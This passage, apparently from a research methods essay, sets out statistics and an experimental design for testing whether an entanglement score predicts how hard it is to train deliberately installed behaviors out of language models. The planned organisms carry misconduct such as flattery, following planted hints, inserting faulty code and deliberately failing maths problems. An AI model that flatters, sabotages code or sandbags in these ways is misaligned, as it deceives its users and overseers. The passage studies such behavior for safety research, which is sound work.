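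This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it has happened with real measures. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analyzed about 150 networks from a contest to predict generalization. In one of the two tasks, a measure of the shape of the weights fell as accuracy rose within each group of same-depth networks, but rose with accuracy when they pooled the groups. A measure of the weights' size showed the opposite pattern, rising with accuracy within each group and falling as accuracy rose in the pooled data.

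Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by comparing networks that differed in just one setting, then averaging the results. They imagined a measure that captures only a network's depth and ranks networks of equal depth at random. It would have a rank correlation of 0.36 over their whole collection but only 0.11 on the controlled average.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected that an average can still hide failures. They tested 24 measures on many pairs of settings, such as two depths with everything else equal, and trained ten networks at each setting. Every measure, including some that did well on average, got the direction of the change wrong every time for at least one pair. They argue that a theory should be judged by its worst result within the range of settings it claims to cover.

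That standard is too strict for a small experiment, in which the worst result may be due to chance. Dziugaite and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding pairs of settings whose generalization gaps differed by less than random variation would produce. Of 4,000 pairs that differed only in network width, 328 remained. In a removal experiment, 200 steps and 210 steps should count as a tie if repeated runs of the same behavior vary by 50 steps. The experimenter can then report the score's performance for every combination of installation and removal recipe, with an interval for each, and look for combinations where the score reliably predicts the wrong order.

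The removal recipe needs this treatment as much as the installation recipe does. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* tested whether good behavior survived later training, and found that this depended partly on which prompts the later training used.

If the score predicts the outcome within recipes, the last step is to apply it unchanged to new behaviors and a new model family. New random seeds don't provide this test, and neither does a second copy of a behavior already used to choose the layer.

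### Behaviors that outlast the budget

Some behaviors will remain when the training budget runs out, say at step 1,000. Recording them as removed at that step would be false, and leaving them out would discard the most durable cases. Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning the true value is known only to be above some limit. Survival times are censored in the same way for patients who are still alive when a medical study ends.

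The concordance index, widely used in those studies, handles censoring by comparing pairs. It is the share of comparable pairs that the score puts in the right order, with ties in the score counting as half. A useless score gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Here are five invented behaviors with a budget of 1,000 steps:

| Behavior | Entanglement score | Steps to removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | More than 1,000 |
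| B | 0.7 | 600 |
| C | 0.6 | More than 1,000 |
| D | 0.4 | 300 |
| E | 0.2 | 400 |

Five behaviors make ten pairs. Nobody knows whether A or C would have lasted longer, so that pair drops out and nine remain. The score wrongly ranks B above C and D above E, although C and E lasted longer. The other seven pairs are right, so the index is 7/9, or 0.78. Leaving out A and C entirely would give 2/3, or 0.67, from only three pairs.

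The index depends on the budget. If the experimenter had stopped at 500 steps, B would have been censored too, and the score would have ranked six of seven comparable pairs correctly, for an index of 0.86. *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data* describes this dependence as a known weakness of the standard version. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* adds that the comparable pairs aren't representative, since two low-risk patients will often both outlive the study. In removal experiments, the missing pairs are those in which both behaviors are very durable, so the index reveals little about whether the score can rank them.

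All runs should therefore have the same budget. *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models* describes a version of the index that counts only pairs whose shorter time falls before a fixed limit. This version makes it easier to compare studies with different budgets.

If a run damages the model beyond the capability limit and the experimenter stops it at step 200, recording the behavior as censored at that step means it can't be compared with behaviors that took longer to remove. The removal has failed, so it is better to let the run continue. If the model never meets both conditions, the experimenter can then record the behavior as not removed within the full budget.

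### How uncertain the published correlations are

A correlation from a few models is much less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The usual way to get a rough 95% interval converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is nearly constant:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

Here n is the number of independent models. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, and the experimenter converts both ends back into correlations. Rank correlations have slightly wider intervals than this formula gives.

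Chen and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.74 between their alignment gap and relearning across 24 unlearned models. This correlation has a z of −0.95 with a standard error of 0.22, which gives a plausible range of −1.38 to −0.52 for z, or −0.88 to −0.48 for the correlation. The values listed in the paper instead give a correlation of about −0.3, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.12.

These intervals assume 24 independent models, but the models came from only four unlearning methods. Each method contributed six, from three sizes of forget set and two sizes of language model, and the researchers used a single random seed throughout. Models made by the same method tend to resemble each other, so six of them carry less information than six models made in unrelated ways. A standard approximation for the effective number is:

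effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × a × b]

m is the number of models per method, a is the correlation between the scores of two models made by the same method, and b is the same correlation for their outcomes. The paper doesn't report a or b, but it is easy to see how much they matter:

| a and b | Effective number of models | Rough 95% interval for −0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | −0.88 to −0.48 |
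| 0.45 | 12 | −0.92 to −0.29 |
| 0.7 | 7 | −0.96 to 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.99 to 0.77 |

Results within each method are probably quite similar, since the gap mostly separates pruning from the other methods. The formula is unreliable for very small numbers, but a simpler argument leads to much the same conclusion. Four methods can be ranked in 24 orders, so a useless score would rank all four correctly about 4% of the time, and even a perfect ranking would be only moderate evidence.

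Clustering reduces the effective sample size less when the repeated measurements are less alike. *Layered Mutability* had 30 observations for each result, from three seeds and ten tasks, and estimated that they were equivalent to between 18 and 27 independent observations.

Ataee and Triantafillou found a correlation of 0.65 between the internal shift on the forget set and relearning across 11 models. The interval, 0.08 to 0.90, is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very strong one. Each model came from a different method, which reduces clustering, but some methods are close variants of each other, and all 11 results come from one base model and one benchmark. Without the three collapsed models, the rank correlation was slightly higher at 0.68, but the interval for the remaining eight was wider, from −0.05 to 0.94.

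Small studies also tend to overestimate the correlations they detect. With 11 models, a correlation's confidence interval excludes zero only if the correlation exceeds about 0.6 in magnitude. If the true value is 0.4, a study of that size can report a clear success only by overestimating it. An experimenter needs about 29 independent behaviors to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

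The simplest way to handle clustering is a bootstrap that resamples whole behaviors. The experimenter draws behaviors at random with replacement, keeps all the seeds and recipes for each one together, recalculates the result, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Adding seeds then makes each behavior's removal measurement more precise but does not count as adding behaviors.

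### Changing entanglement directly

A correlation between entanglement and durability across behaviors doesn't show that entanglement makes behaviors durable. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between a training setting that affects generalization by changing the measure and one that changes both separately. Longer installation, for example, might separately change a behavior's entanglement score and how hard it is to remove.

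A score can be useful for prediction without being a cause. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a simple classifier whose error can be estimated from the size of its weights. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes their size but none of the classifier's decisions, so the size is informative only because of how training produced it. A developer could use such an entanglement score to predict which behaviors will take longest to remove, as long as new models come from a similar process, but would need evidence that lowering the score makes a behavior easier to remove before trying to do so for that purpose.

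An experiment that lowers the score by adding it to the training objective as a penalty would be hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that such a penalty can make training harder, and that ordinary training may already reduce the measure. The score can also fall without the model sharing any less. For example, moving all the forget-set embeddings a fixed distance from the retain-set embeddings lowers the Entanglement Score, even if the same weights still produce both.

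It is better to change which weights each kind of example trains, as the gradient-masking experiments on biology did, and then check whether removal becomes easier. Those experiments may have changed localization along with entanglement. To keep the behavior equally localized in every model, an experimenter could train it into the same small set of added weights each time and vary only how many of the useful examples also train those weights.

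This intervention needs a check that doesn't use the score. The experimenter can switch off the reserved weights and measure how much useful capability disappears. If no version loses any, performance on the useful examples never came to depend on those weights, and the experimenter can't use the removal results to test the hypothesis.

### Diagnosing a misleading result

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
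|---|---|---|
| The score predicts removal cost across all models but not within any recipe | The recipe affects both | Compare behaviors within each recipe |
| Only one layer gives a good prediction | The experimenter found that layer by chance | Test the same layer on new behaviors |
| The behavior's initial rate predicts removal cost equally well | The score reflects installation strength | Match the rates, then shrink the adapters to compare strength |
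| A model without the behavior gets the same score as the model with it | The score reflects the topic or trigger | Subtract the original model's score |
| Reinstalling a behavior changes its score a lot | The score depends on incidental training settings | Compare repeat installations with differences between behaviors |
| Every behavior disappears within a few steps | The organisms are fragile or the learning rate is too high | Use sturdier installations or a lower rate |
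| Hardly any behavior disappears | Removal training had no effect | Check that the model's answers changed during training |
| The highest-scoring models barely relearn | Removal damaged them | Teach them an unrelated new behavior |
| The score predicts removal cost, savings and shift gap equally well | A general property, such as installation strength, drives all three | Add that property to the rival predictors |

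The last symptom, a score that predicts every outcome, may mean that the score is measuring something other than overlap, even though it looks like success. Overlap predicted only some of the outcomes in the two-weight model.

### A worked design

The following experiment would test a score that compares a forget set with a retain set. The numbers are suggestions to adjust after a pilot.

| Part | Make-up | Models |
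|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 8 behaviors, 2 installation recipes, 1 seed, 1 model family | 16 |
| Main test | 40 other behaviors, 2 installation recipes, 2 seeds, 2 model families | 320 |
| Intervention | 10 of the 40 behaviors, 3 levels of sharing, 3 seeds, 1 model family | 90 |
| Controls that never learned the behavior | 1 for each behavior, recipe and family in the main test, and 1 for each behavior and level of sharing in the intervention | 190 |

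**Behaviors and installation.** The 40 test behaviors should cover different kinds of misconduct, such as flattery, following planted hints, inserting faulty code and deliberately failing mathematics problems. Small variations on one template would count as far fewer than 40 behaviors. One recipe trains a LoRA adapter on example answers, and the other uses direct preference optimization. Each behavior should appear on 70% to 90% of the relevant inputs and leave general capability within three points of the original model's. Before computing a behavior's score, the experimenter replaces the behavior if it can't meet both conditions.

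The main outcome is how many steps it takes to remove the behavior. Each organism goes through two removal recipes separately, one with targeted corrections mixed with useful work and one with ordinary conversations, each limited to 2,000 steps. Removal succeeds at the first test where the behavior is within five points of its rate in the control and capability has fallen by no more than three points. Collateral damage is measured when the behavior's rate has halved, which gives a second result for behaviors that never reach the threshold.

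**Savings.** After targeted removal, the experimenter retrains each organism and its control on the same new examples of the behavior. The control has had the same removal training. Relearning is complete when the behavior returns to half its original rate. The comparison excludes any organism in which removal failed. If the measure failed to predict savings, that would count only against the claim about relearning.

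To measure the shift gap, the experimenter tests the behavior before and after removal on three groups of changed inputs, all written before any scores exist, and reports both rates for each group. A strong correlation between the score and the shift gap would suggest that the score reflects a more general property.

The experimenter averages the results across seeds and calculates a concordance index over the 40 behaviors for each of the eight combinations of installation recipe, removal recipe and model family. The main result is the average of the eight indices, with a confidence interval from bootstrapping over behaviors. The experimenter does all tuning on the first model family, then applies the score unchanged to the second.

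With 40 behaviors and little censoring, a useless score would have an index near 0.5, with an interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.61. That is precise enough for a rule set in advance:

- **The score fails as a predictor** if the upper end of the interval is below 0.65. Even the most favorable plausible value would then be too low to help a developer much.
- **The score succeeds as a predictor** if the lower end is above 0.5 and adding the score to the cheap rivals clearly improves predictions for behaviors left out of the fitting.
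- **The score is redundant** if it predicts removal cost but adds nothing to the rivals.
- **The causal claim fails** if more sharing costs more capability when the reserved weights are switched off, but makes removal under targeted training neither slower nor more damaging, with an interval narrow enough to exclude a 20% slowdown.

Any other result is inconclusive. If the score's relationship to the outcome reliably reverses in one recipe, the claim would cover only the recipes where the score worked, regardless of the average across recipes.

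The design requires 616 models, whereas Szablewski and colleagues trained or distilled 157, most of them with about a billion parameters. An experimenter with less compute should drop the second seed before dropping any behaviors. That would cut the main test from 320 models to 160 and keep all 40 behaviors. Halving the behaviors would also cut it to 160 models, but would widen the interval by about 40%.
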